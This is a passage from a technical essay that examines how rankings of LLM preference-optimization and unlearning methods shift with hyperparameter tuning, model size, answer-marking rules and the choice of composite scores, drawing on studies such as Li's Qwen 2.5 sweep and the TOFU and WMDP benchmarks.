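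The judge was also unreliable, agreeing with the correct preference only about 70% of the time. If its errors are random, an algorithm with a true win rate of p would have a measured win rate of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. A true gap of 10 points would then look like 4, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Random errors would also keep any algorithm from scoring above 70% except by luck, yet GRPO scored 75%. The errors may therefore be partly systematic, for instance in favor of a style that training encourages, and such errors would not average out with more prompts.

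These numbers support a top group, but it is unclear exactly which methods belong in it. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline do well on both tasks. Spangher and colleagues also name IPO and Best-of-N as leaders, but those two do well only on summaries. RSO is not among their leaders, yet it is within three points of the best method on dialogue.

The tuning grid may also have affected the ranking. Most algorithms did best at a learning rate of 1e-7, the lowest value in the stated grid, so their true optimum may be lower. Seven algorithms have a best run at 5e-7, which is not in the stated grid, and it is unclear whether the others were tested at that value. Some runs also got a high reward by repeating the same text, so choosing runs partly by reward could leave an algorithm represented by a broken model.

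Spangher and colleagues collect new preferences during training, so their DPO is closer to reinforcement learning than the version Gorbatovski tuned. The parameter β must also be defined differently, because Spangher's best DPO runs on summaries used β = 0. In standard DPO, that value would make the loss constant and the model would learn nothing.

### The best run and the expected run

Papers usually rank methods by their best run. That is the right comparison for someone who can afford the same search, but most users try only a few settings. Suppose method A scores 70 with one setting in ten and 50 with the rest, while method B scores 66 with six settings in ten and 60 with the rest. A wins if the ranking uses the best run. With a single random try, A averages 52 and B averages 63.6. With k random tries, the expected best score is

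$$A:\ 50 + 20\,(1-0.9^k), \qquad B:\ 60 + 6\,(1-0.4^k).$$

At five tries this gives 58.2 for A and 65.9 for B, and A does not overtake B until the sixteenth try. The correct ranking therefore depends on the user's tuning budget.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this pattern in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They trained Phi-3 Medium on safety preferences with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a variant of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length. At their best settings, the three methods were nearly equal, and DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time. They then compared each method's 75th-percentile run, the one that beats three quarters of that method's other runs. In this comparison, DPO beat SimPO only 44.3% of the time, and many DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model. They recommend SimPO as a starting point for this reason.

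Their search was unequal, though. For each learning rate and training length, it tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own parameters, six of LN-DPO's and five of DPO's. More tries raise the best score even if the methods are equally good. If every setting were a random draw from the same normal distribution, the best of 24 would exceed the best of five by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Neighboring settings give similar results, so the advantage from extra tries is probably smaller, but it could account for some of SimPO's narrow lead at the top.

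The 75th percentile avoids this bias but introduces another, because it depends on how wide a range the experimenter searches. DPO's values of β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5, a factor of 2.5. A method looks more robust when its grid covers only sensible values than when the grid extends into bad ones. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each range until results stopped improving or became erratic, which is a reasonable rule but does not make the ranges comparable. Practitioners would like to know how each method performs over the settings people actually try, but no study here measures that.

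The sweep on Llama 8B shows the same effect on a smaller scale. ORPO has the best single run there, at 28.3%. Ranking each method by the average of its three best settings instead puts IPO first, at 27.1%, and ORPO fourth, at 25.7%. Under both rankings, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones.

### Whether good settings carry over

Tuning would be easier if a good setting for one model worked on the next. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good DPO settings transfer across five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study varied the learning rate and β together and scored the trained models on eleven benchmarks.

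The choice of setting mattered more than the decision to use DPO. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were 295 points apart in Elo, a rating computed from pairwise contests. A gap of that size means the better model wins about 84% of the time. The best setting improved on the SFT model by 176 points, a win rate of 73%, while the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. A comparison that uses a bad setting for DPO could therefore favor almost any other method.

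To test whether tuning transfers between model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine settings shared by every size by their scores on chat benchmarks. The rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a Spearman correlation of 0.70, and those at 4, 8 and 14 billion had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with each other. Every correlation between the smaller and larger models was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. Correlations between random rankings of nine settings have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the weaker values could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that tuning on the small models helps with the large ones.

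Settings transferred even less well between datasets. Mahadik and colleagues measured this with regret, which is 0 for the best of the nine settings and 1 for the worst. They took the best setting for one preference dataset, Dolci, and applied it to another, UltraFeedback. Regret was 0 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.25 at 1.7 billion, 0.67 at 4 billion, and 1 at both 8 and 14 billion, where the best setting for Dolci was the worst for UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback took only 469 steps, against about 2,031 on Dolci, so part of the reversal may come from the length of training, since shorter runs tend to need higher learning rates.

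This evidence is limited because each setting had only one training seed and some of the best values were at the edge of the grid. Regret also doesn't measure how many points a user loses, since the nine scores might lie close together. But the practical advice seems sound. A short trial on the target model was a better guide than a borrowed setting. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the model's size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing at that point found the best setting, while copying the choice from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst. Equal tuning may therefore take much less compute than a full sweep for every method.

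### Weak baselines in papers that introduce a method

Ahrabian and colleagues report that researchers commonly run a grid search for their new method and compare its best version with a baseline at fixed default settings. Because settings transfer badly, a default copied from another paper could put the baseline anywhere in its range of results. The new method would then appear to win even if the two were equally good.

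Research on image generators had this problem earlier. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), which Li cites as a precedent, Lucic and colleagues also found that the variant that looked best depended on the computing budget, and that a weaker algorithm with more tries could beat a stronger one with fewer. They proposed reporting the expected score at each budget instead of a single best score. Researchers in preference optimization have largely not adopted this practice, and unlearning papers also use unevenly tuned baselines.

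*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) illustrates a subtler form of the problem. It introduces f-RPO, a family of losses that learn from a ranked list of answers instead of a pair, and compares it with Mallows-RCPO and PL-DPO, which extends DPO to ranked lists. Every method uses the same learning rate (5e-5) and β (0.1). Some version of f-RPO wins on all four models in the chat evaluation, often by a lot. On Llama 3B, the best version of f-RPO beats the untrained base model 94.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for PL-DPO. On Llama 8B, the figures are 55.3% and 48.6%.

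Giving every method the same settings does not tune them equally. In Gorbatovski's sweep on Llama 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO, 0.0003 for NCA and 1.0 for SimPO. DPO and NCA needed values ten times apart even though they define β in the same way. The shared β of 0.1 in Haldar and colleagues' comparison may therefore suit one loss and handicap another. They report no separate search for f-RPO either, so the bias could go in either direction, and f-RPO's lead might grow with tuning. The 26-point gap is also far larger than the gaps between well-tuned relatives of DPO, so it would be rash to attribute all of it to settings. Their five training seeds per method can't show how much of the gap comes from settings, because every seed uses the same learning rate and β.

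## Does the order change with model size?

Researchers mostly compare methods on small models because training large ones costs far more, and they hope the order holds for larger ones. For preference optimization, the most direct test is Li's, in which SimPO rose from last of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. But more than the size changed between those two rankings, so the reversal may not be due to size alone.

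### A near-complete reversal

Li made about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, at four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, which has 1,319 grade-school math problems in its test set. The SFT runs learned from the dataset's worked solutions. The preference methods learned from pairs of answers written by a model, except KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Every method at every size used the same learning rate and the same short training, which works out to about 150 updates. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

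| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters the order is SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO. At 7 billion it is SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT. Li calls this a complete reversal, which is nearly right, since nine of the ten pairs swapped and Kendall's tau is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Only IPO and KTO kept their order, and they are about one point apart at both sizes, so tau could easily have been −1. A random order of five methods would be at least this close to a full reversal only 4% of the time.

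The whole order also changes abruptly between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The four methods tested at 3 billion finish in the same order as at 1.5 billion. At 0.5 billion the methods can hardly be ranked, because four of the five score within 0.7 points of each other and the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of 1.3 points.

The math results matter for alignment because developers use the same training methods, with other data, to teach refusals and other safe behavior. A reversal on math shows that the ranking of these methods can depend on the setup. It doesn't show which method makes a large model safest, because math accuracy doesn't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests or has lost knowledge that a developer tried to remove.

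### Answer format

There are two common ways to mark a GSM8K answer. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, includes code for both. Its strict rule accepts a number only after four hash signs, the format of the dataset's own solutions, and its flexible rule takes the last number in the answer. Li used different software, but its two rules have almost the same names and presumably work the same way. The scores above are strict. The flexible scores, from an appendix, look quite different at 7 billion parameters:

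| Method | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, flexible | 7B, strict minus flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 80.3 | −3.9 |
| IPO | 52.3 | 83.1 | −1.7 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 82.5 | −2.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 85.0 | −1.1 |
| SimPO | 43.1 | 81.0 | +4.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO leads SFT by 9.4 points under strict marking but by only 0.7 under flexible marking, which is less than the standard error of either score. The 7B order under flexible marking is DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, SFT. Kendall's tau between this order and the flexible-marking order at 1.5B is −0.2. Two random orders of five methods would have a tau that low or lower 41% of the time.

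SFT is also not quite comparable with the other methods, because it trained on different data. Among the four preference methods alone, tau is −0.67 with strict marking and +0.33 with flexible marking. SFT falls sharply and DPO rises under both rules, but SimPO rises from last to first only under strict marking. Under flexible marking, it is last at both sizes.

The flexible scores don't measure reasoning ability alone, though. A strict score can exceed a flexible one only if the model sometimes gives the right answer in the required place and then writes another number. SimPO's model must have done this on at least 64 problems, all of which the flexible rule marked wrong. A fairer rule might accept an answer that passes either test. SimPO would then score at least 85.8% and SFT at least 80.3%. If those minimums were the actual scores, SimPO would still lead by 5.5 points. Format clearly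 explains much of the gap, but the exact share depends on how one treats text after the answer.

The 3-billion-parameter results are even harder to interpret. The untrained model scores 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% under flexible marking, so it could solve most of the problems but didn't present the answers as required. After training, the flexible scores fall by about 20 points, to 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. The ranking at this size may mostly reflect which method harmed the model least.

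### SimPO's settings

In the comparison of DPO variants, Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5. Li describes the comparison's settings as published defaults, but the SimPO settings are not. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who introduced the method in *SimPO*, searched β only between 2.0 and 2.5, at least twenty times Li's value. After their own search, Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a β of 1.0 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2.

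The SimPO loss shows why this matters. Write Δ for the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma).$$

The expression inside σ reaches zero when Δ = γ/β. With the settings that Meng and colleagues chose for their four models, this happens when Δ is between 0.12 and 0.8, meaning that a token in the preferred answer is on average 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely as a token in the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, Δ would have to be 5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 148, far higher than any sensible model reaches.

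As a result, the loss gives almost the same weight to pairs that the model orders correctly and pairs that it orders wrongly. Each pair's weight in the gradient is σ(γ − βΔ). Under Li's settings, this is 0.65 for a wrongly ordered pair with Δ = −1 and 0.60 for a correctly ordered pair with Δ = 1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which Meng and colleagues used in one of their setups, the weights are 0.95 and 0.27. *ξ-DPO* (2026), an analysis of SimPO's parameters, likewise finds that a larger β concentrates training on wrongly ordered pairs and that the outcome is highly sensitive to β. Rafailov and colleagues had found that models degenerated when DPO lacked such weighting, so SimPO's poor scores on the small models may well come from Li's settings.

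The setting does not explain why SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters. Perhaps a model that already solves most problems has little to learn except the format, and an almost uniform push is enough for that. But a better β could raise SimPO from last place at 1.5 billion, which would make the reversal smaller. The choice of settings could affect the rank of every other method in the table too. Mahadik and colleagues found that good DPO settings on small Qwen models were often poor on larger ones, so keeping the settings fixed across sizes can create a reversal by itself.

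Meng and colleagues' own data provide a partial check on the 7B result. They tuned every method separately on four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training on general chat preferences, and measured GSM8K as a side effect. SimPO scored below the SFT model on all four. On the Instruct version of Llama 3 8B, the order of the same five methods from best to worst was SFT, IPO, KTO, SimPO, DPO. This order has a tau of 0.8 with Li's order at 1.5 billion parameters and −0.6 with the order at 7 billion. The training data were too different for this to refute the 7B result, but it does show that model size alone doesn't put SimPO ahead on math at this scale.

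The other half of the reversal, DPO overtaking SFT, has better support. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six losses. DPO reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while the others reached 87 to 88%. Like Li's 7B model, this model already solves most of the problems.

### Seeds and low-rank training

A bug in the training software makes the error bars at 7 billion parameters unreliable. The component that shuffles the data used the same seed in every run, whatever seed Li requested, so supposedly independent runs were nearly always exact copies. Li found and fixed the bug, then retrained the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three different seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, although SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%.

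At 3 billion parameters, DPO had two corrected runs, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and the other methods had one each. At 7 billion, no method had a corrected run, so the two seeds per method amount to a single run, and the standard deviation of zero in Li's table comes from the bug. If seed noise at 7 billion is about 2 points, as at the smaller sizes, SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT under strict marking is still too large to be luck, but its 2-point lead over DPO could easily be luck.

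The 7B runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by freezing the model and training small matrices added to its layers, whereas the smaller models in the table had all their weights trained. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li repeated three methods at 3 billion parameters with LoRA and got almost the same scores as with full training: 18.0% for SFT, 16.0% for DPO and 6.9% for SimPO. Li concludes that model size caused the reversal.

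This control has several weaknesses. The models lose most of their marks to format, which leaves little room for LoRA to show an effect, and LoRA could matter at 7 billion parameters even if it doesn't at 3 billion. Two of the three LoRA scores also match the original full-training scores to two decimals, which is surprising for separate experiments. Most importantly, the LoRA runs used the same learning rate as full training, 1e-6, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one. SFT gained only 0.6 points over the untrained 7B model, as you would expect if it had barely learned anything. DPO and SimPO did improve at that rate, so it wasn't too low for every method, but it may have been too low for SFT. Tuned 7B runs with all weights trained would settle the matter, but they could not fit on Li's hardware.

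### Other tasks and the twenty variants

Li also reports a change of order between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, but the MATH scores are too close to rank the methods. On MATH, the 1.5B models finish in the order SFT, SimPO, KTO, SGRPO, DPO. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, had come first on GSM8K with 58.0%, and tau between the two tasks is zero. All five MATH scores lie between 26.5% and 27.0%, and a score on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The choice of method probably made little difference to how this short training on easy problems affected performance on hard ones. The same models differ by only 0.5 points on three tests of general reasoning.

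Li tested DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and no variant significantly beat DPO. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO (p = 0.013), but Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, to correct for the 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, though this may be due to the β setting used for SimPO.

Li says that five seeds gave 80% power to detect effects of one point. But DPO's scores varied so much between seeds that the chance of detecting a one-point gain was about 11% at the usual significance threshold and about 1% at the corrected one. To have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, a variant would have to be about 5.5 points better than DPO, and somewhat more because the noise was estimated from so few runs. The sweep rules out large improvements over DPO at these settings, but every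 variant could have been two points better without the difference being detected.

The p-values depend on a spread in scores across seeds that is hard to explain. Li writes that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss under all five seeds, apparently because of the same shuffling bug. Identical models should get identical scores, since the evaluation always picked the most likely next token, yet every variant has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points.

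ORPO's lead may still be real, plausibly because its loss includes the SFT loss. Plain SFT scored 54.4% at this size, half a point more than ORPO. If the lead comes from the SFT term, it could disappear on a 7B model, where SFT did worst.

### Safety results at several sizes

Evidence on safety itself is more limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys work that relates safety to model size. It finds that most of this work covers only two to five sizes or mixes different model families, and that papers define the level of safety differently. Two recent comparisons use roughly the same model family across sizes, and in both the same method ranks first at every size.

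*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) introduces SRP, which adds reflections on safety to the text a model reads during pretraining. At 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, models trained with SRP had a lower attack success rate than ordinary models and models that got safety training only after pretraining. In classifying content as safe or unsafe, the models with only later safety training quickly narrowed the gap as size increased, but were still behind at 4 billion.

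*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the preference pairs in stages. At all three sizes of Qwen3 tested, models trained in stages gave fewer harmful answers, and the difference grew with model size. On a larger dataset, staged training on half the data led to harmful answers on 24.4% of unfamiliar test prompts, compared with 58.5% for standard DPO on all the data.

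These results are some evidence against the idea that model size routinely changes rankings. But each compares a new method with only one or two baselines chosen by its inventors, and large leads are the most likely to survive a change of setup. With two methods and three sizes, the same method would win at every size by chance a quarter of the time. Neither comparison tests whether closely ranked methods keep their order, and Li found most of the changes in order among such methods. As size increases, one lead narrows on the classification task while the other widens, so there is no general rule for predicting the gap at a larger size.

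Rankings from models below about 4 billion parameters may be riskier to extrapolate from than rankings from larger models. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of finished models, found that safety scores within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families rose with size up to about that point and then flattened, and that the developer's choice of post-training mattered more than size. Comparisons below that point may partly measure which method a weak model can learn from. Li's ranking changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clear gap between pairwise and pointwise losses at 8 billion but not at 3 billion. In their tuned math runs on Qwen, only three of 28 pairs of methods swapped order between 7 and 14 billion. The threshold is speculative, however, and it may not apply to resistance to deliberate attack, since *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found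 larger models more vulnerable in most open families.

### Training curves that cross

An order can also change on a single model if training continues for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and math problems that a program can check. They describe the share of problems solved after an amount of compute C by an S-shaped curve:

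$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe with a low C_mid improves quickly, but if its A is also low, a slower recipe with a higher A will eventually overtake it.

The results for batch size, the number of answers the model learns from in each update, show how late the order can change. A batch of 768 had a ceiling of 61.0% and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, while a batch of 2,048 had a ceiling of 64.5% and a midpoint of 10,909. Assuming a starting score of 30%, the fitted curves put the small batch ahead by 58% to 43% after 8,000 GPU-hours, and the large batch overtakes it only at about 38,000. A researcher who stopped at 8,000 would therefore choose the small batch, even though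 its ceiling is 3.5 points lower. Three repeats of one recipe suggested an error of about 2 points for a ceiling, so the difference is probably real, if modest.

The order of complete recipes can also change, and Khatri and colleagues warn that methods which look better on a small compute budget can be worse on a large one. For stable recipes, however, a curve fitted to the first half of training closely predicted the second half, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Researchers can therefore foresee a change in order by comparing these curves instead of scores at a single point in training. Unstable recipes are harder to predict because their performance can collapse.

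How much a component matters also depends on the rest of the recipe. Switching from the DAPO loss to CISPO raised the performance ceiling considerably in a basic setup. In the final recipe, ScaleRL, the two losses reached similar ceilings, and CISPO only got there faster. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in the basic setup. In ScaleRL, it made almost no difference on the 8B model but helped again on a much larger one.

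Khatri and colleagues trained that larger model only with ScaleRL and the version without the precise arithmetic, so they can't say whether the order of whole recipes depends on model size. CISPO was one of the best losses in their study at 8 billion parameters, but in Li's study a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 5% of the problems, far fewer than the untrained model. This apparent reversal is better evidence of a broken or different implementation than of an effect of size, because Li's CISPO runs had numerical failures and the two papers describe the loss differently.

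A ranking of SFT methods may fail to predict how the models will rank after reinforcement learning, even when model size stays the same. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* gives many examples in which the model with the better SFT score did not gain more from reinforcement learning, and in some cases it ended up substantially worse.

### How often small models predict large ones

Measuring how reliable small experiments are requires training many options at both small and large sizes. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for pretraining data in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, or 1,050 models in all. They ranked the collections by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and measured how often the better of two collections at a small size was also the better one at 1 billion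 parameters.

The order at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs, a tau of roughly 0.6. Extrapolating trends fitted over several sizes did no better for the same compute in any of eight versions. This is surprising, because extrapolation can predict that two trends will cross and the order will change, which is impossible with a ranking at one size. Magnusson and colleagues take the 80% as a sign that real crossings are fairly rare, but they also see the trends cross often and find it hard to tell real crossings from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between repeated runs on the same data was up to 2 points.

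The model sizes in that test differ by a factor of about seven. Li's 1.5B and 7B models differ by a factor of less than five, yet the 1.5B results correctly predicted the order of only 10% of pairs at 7B, or 40% with flexible marking. *DataDecide* ranks pretraining data using 300 pairs, while Li ranks training methods using only ten. The experiments also differ in ways that favor a stable order in *DataDecide*. Magnusson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each model size and averaged over ten tests, while Li kept one learning rate throughout and relied on one test. The text collections in *DataDecide* also range from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected ones, so the better collection in many pairs was probably easy to predict.

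The accuracy of predictions also depended greatly on the test. Small models predicted the winner with very little compute on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing unless they came from partly trained models of the target size. Predictions stayed close to guessing throughout on two math benchmarks, including GSM8K, which is Li's main test. GSM8K is thus among the tests on which small models were least informative, at least below 1 billion parameters.

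A finer measure sometimes solved this problem. On two programming benchmarks, the small models failed so often that their accuracy was useless for ranking. When Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded the probability that each small model gave to the correct solution, the share of correctly predicted pairs rose from about chance to 80%. On math, this helped only when they also used probabilities to score the large models. Researchers who compare safety methods on small models could similarly record the probability of a refusal on each harmful prompt, as well as whether the model refused.

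## Does the choice of score decide the order?

When Li marked the same answers by a more lenient rule, SimPO fell from first place to fourth among the 7-billion-parameter models. The change was larger in unlearning, where Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods twice using the same trained models and changed only whether the score included privacy. The method that came last in one ranking came first in the other.

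### Forgetting, privacy and utility

The comparison uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The experimenters train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on all the pairs, then use each method to try to remove the 400 pairs about 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenters can also train a reference model that was never exposed to those 400 answers.

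Each unlearned model gets three scores between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combines four measures of how well the model can still produce the answers. The privacy score uses membership inference attacks to measure how similar the model is to the reference model. These attacks use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. The utility score covers the model's answers to questions about other authors and general facts, and the fluency of its answers about the forgotten authors.

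GradDiff, the simplest of the eight methods, minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{GradDiff}} = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}[\ell] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}[\ell],$$

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely. The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing down the probability of the forgotten answers long after the model has stopped giving them. NPO has a built-in brake. Its forget term is

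$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + (p/p_0)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where p is an answer's current probability and p₀ its probability before unlearning. At the start, this pushes as hard as GradDiff. With β = 0.1, the push falls to 54% of its initial strength once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 10, and to about 1% after a drop of 50.

SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the starting model, much as SimPO drops DPO's. RMU pushes the model's internal activations for forget-set text toward a random direction and keeps those for other text near their original values. Of the other four methods, IdkNLL and IdkDPO teach the model to say it doesn't know, AltPO teaches it plausible false answers, and UNDIAL trains it on its own predictions with the forgotten words made less likely.

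### Two rankings of the same models

Each overall score is a harmonic mean, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.76 (2) |
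| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.14 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.69 (4) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Three methods tie in the ranking that includes privacy, which leaves 25 pairs to compare. Six of them keep their order and 19 swap, so tau-b is (6 − 19)/√(25 × 28), or −0.49. Two random orders of eight methods would disagree this strongly only about one time in twenty. The two rankings share two of their three components, which should have made them more alike.

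The harmonic mean accounts for much of this. For forgetting F, privacy P and utility U, it is

$$\frac{3}{1/F + 1/P + 1/U},$$

which can never exceed three times the lowest of the three scores. GradDiff's privacy score of 0.0033 therefore caps its total at about 0.01, however well it does on the other two. The same rule caps AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO at roughly 0.18. Their order relative to each other depends on digits of the privacy score that the table rounds away.

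Even a small weight on privacy changes the winner. If privacy has weight w and the other two scores share the rest equally, GradDiff leads only while w is below about 0.06%, based on the rounded scores. AltPO then leads up to about 4%, RMU up to about 30%, and SimNPO beyond that. With equal weights, w is 33%, so SimNPO ranks first, but RMU would overtake it if w fell just below about 30%.

Some of the order doesn't depend on how the scores are weighted. SimNPO scores higher than UNDIAL and IdkNLL on forgetting, privacy and utility, so it ranks above both under any sensible way of combining the three.

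### Forgetting more than the reference model

The last row of the table helps to explain the reversal. Dorna and colleagues report a score of 0.58 in both rankings for the reference model, which never saw the data, but their formula gives 0.47 when privacy is left out. Six of the eight methods then score higher than the reference model, GradDiff by 0.40.

The reference model's forgetting score is only 0.31 because a model can get parts of an answer right without any information about the author, for instance by repeating words from the question. A score above 0.31 means that the model assigns the true answers a lower probability than a model without that information would. Scoring above 0.31 moves a method up in the ranking without privacy and down in the ranking with privacy. Ranking the methods only by how close their forgetting scores are to 0.31 gives an order that agrees with the three-part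 ranking on 23 of 25 untied pairs.

GradDiff's last place may also be partly due to how Dorna and colleagues chose the models. They allowed 27 tuning trials per method, although the grids they list contain only 24 settings for SimNPO and 20 for GradDiff. They left privacy out when choosing among those trials, which favored models that forget too much. A GradDiff run that forgot less might have scored far better on privacy.

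### Testing the metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve unlearning metrics to see which are accurate. For faithfulness, they trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them, and measured how well each metric separated the two groups. For robustness, they checked how much each metric changed when they compressed an unlearned model to 4-bit numbers or briefly retrained it on the forgotten data.

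Extraction strength ranked first, with 0.92 for faithfulness, 0.79 for robustness and 0.85 overall. It measures how little of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest word for word. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, had the highest faithfulness at 0.95 but scored 0.59 for robustness. The four membership inference attacks scored between 0.81 and 0.93 for faithfulness but between 0.48 and 0.57 for robustness, and three of them ranked lowest overall.

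The privacy score, which reverses the ranking, therefore consists entirely of metrics that did poorly in this test. This is a reason to distrust small differences in privacy, such as 0.50 against 0.48, but a weaker reason to dismiss the gap between 0.63 and 0.003.

The test also doesn't settle the main dispute, which is whether GradDiff went too far in suppressing the answers. It checks whether a metric can distinguish a model that knows the facts from one that never learned them, and GradDiff's model falls outside the range between those two.

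### Moving the right answer

Multiple-choice tests have a simpler flaw, which is that the score can depend on the position of the right answer. WMDP, a common benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge, asks expert questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and counts wrong answers as successful unlearning. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer from position A to position D. The score for GradDiff, an unlearning method, rose from 76 to 100 even though the model had not changed.

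Liao and colleagues found that the unlearned model produced nearly the same gibberish for every question and strongly favored option A. A model that always picks A is right about a quarter of the time if the right answers are spread evenly across the four options, which gives an unlearning score near 75. The score is 100 if the right answer is never A and 0 if it is always A. Averaging over all four positions of the right answer would give such a model a score of 75, the same as guessing.

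Ordinary models also have position biases. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which a small Phi-3 model answered A to a question about radiators in all four orderings. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that rearranging the options or moving the right answer on a set of hard science questions mostly shifted scores by more than 5 points. The 24-point jump for GradDiff is much larger because the model had almost stopped responding to the questions. The flaw therefore distorts comparisons most for methods that damage the model, and it can make those methods look best at forgetting.

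Liao and colleagues propose having a language model judge the written answers instead. Ranking eight methods by their average score on the judge's three unlearning criteria almost completely reverses their order on the biology questions, with 26 of the 27 untied pairs swapping places (tau-b = −0.93). TRU, the method Liao and colleagues introduce, rises from seventh place to first.

But the judge measures more than forgetting. Two of its criteria reward a clear refusal and a helpful suggestion for another topic, which TRU explicitly trains the model to provide. The remaining criterion is supposed to reward answers that avoid the forbidden knowledge, yet GradDiff's gibberish, which reveals none of it, scored 0 out of 10, below the original model's 0.86. The near-total reversal mostly reflects a switch from testing whether the model can still pick the right option to testing whether it refuses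 politely.

### Small changes to the questions

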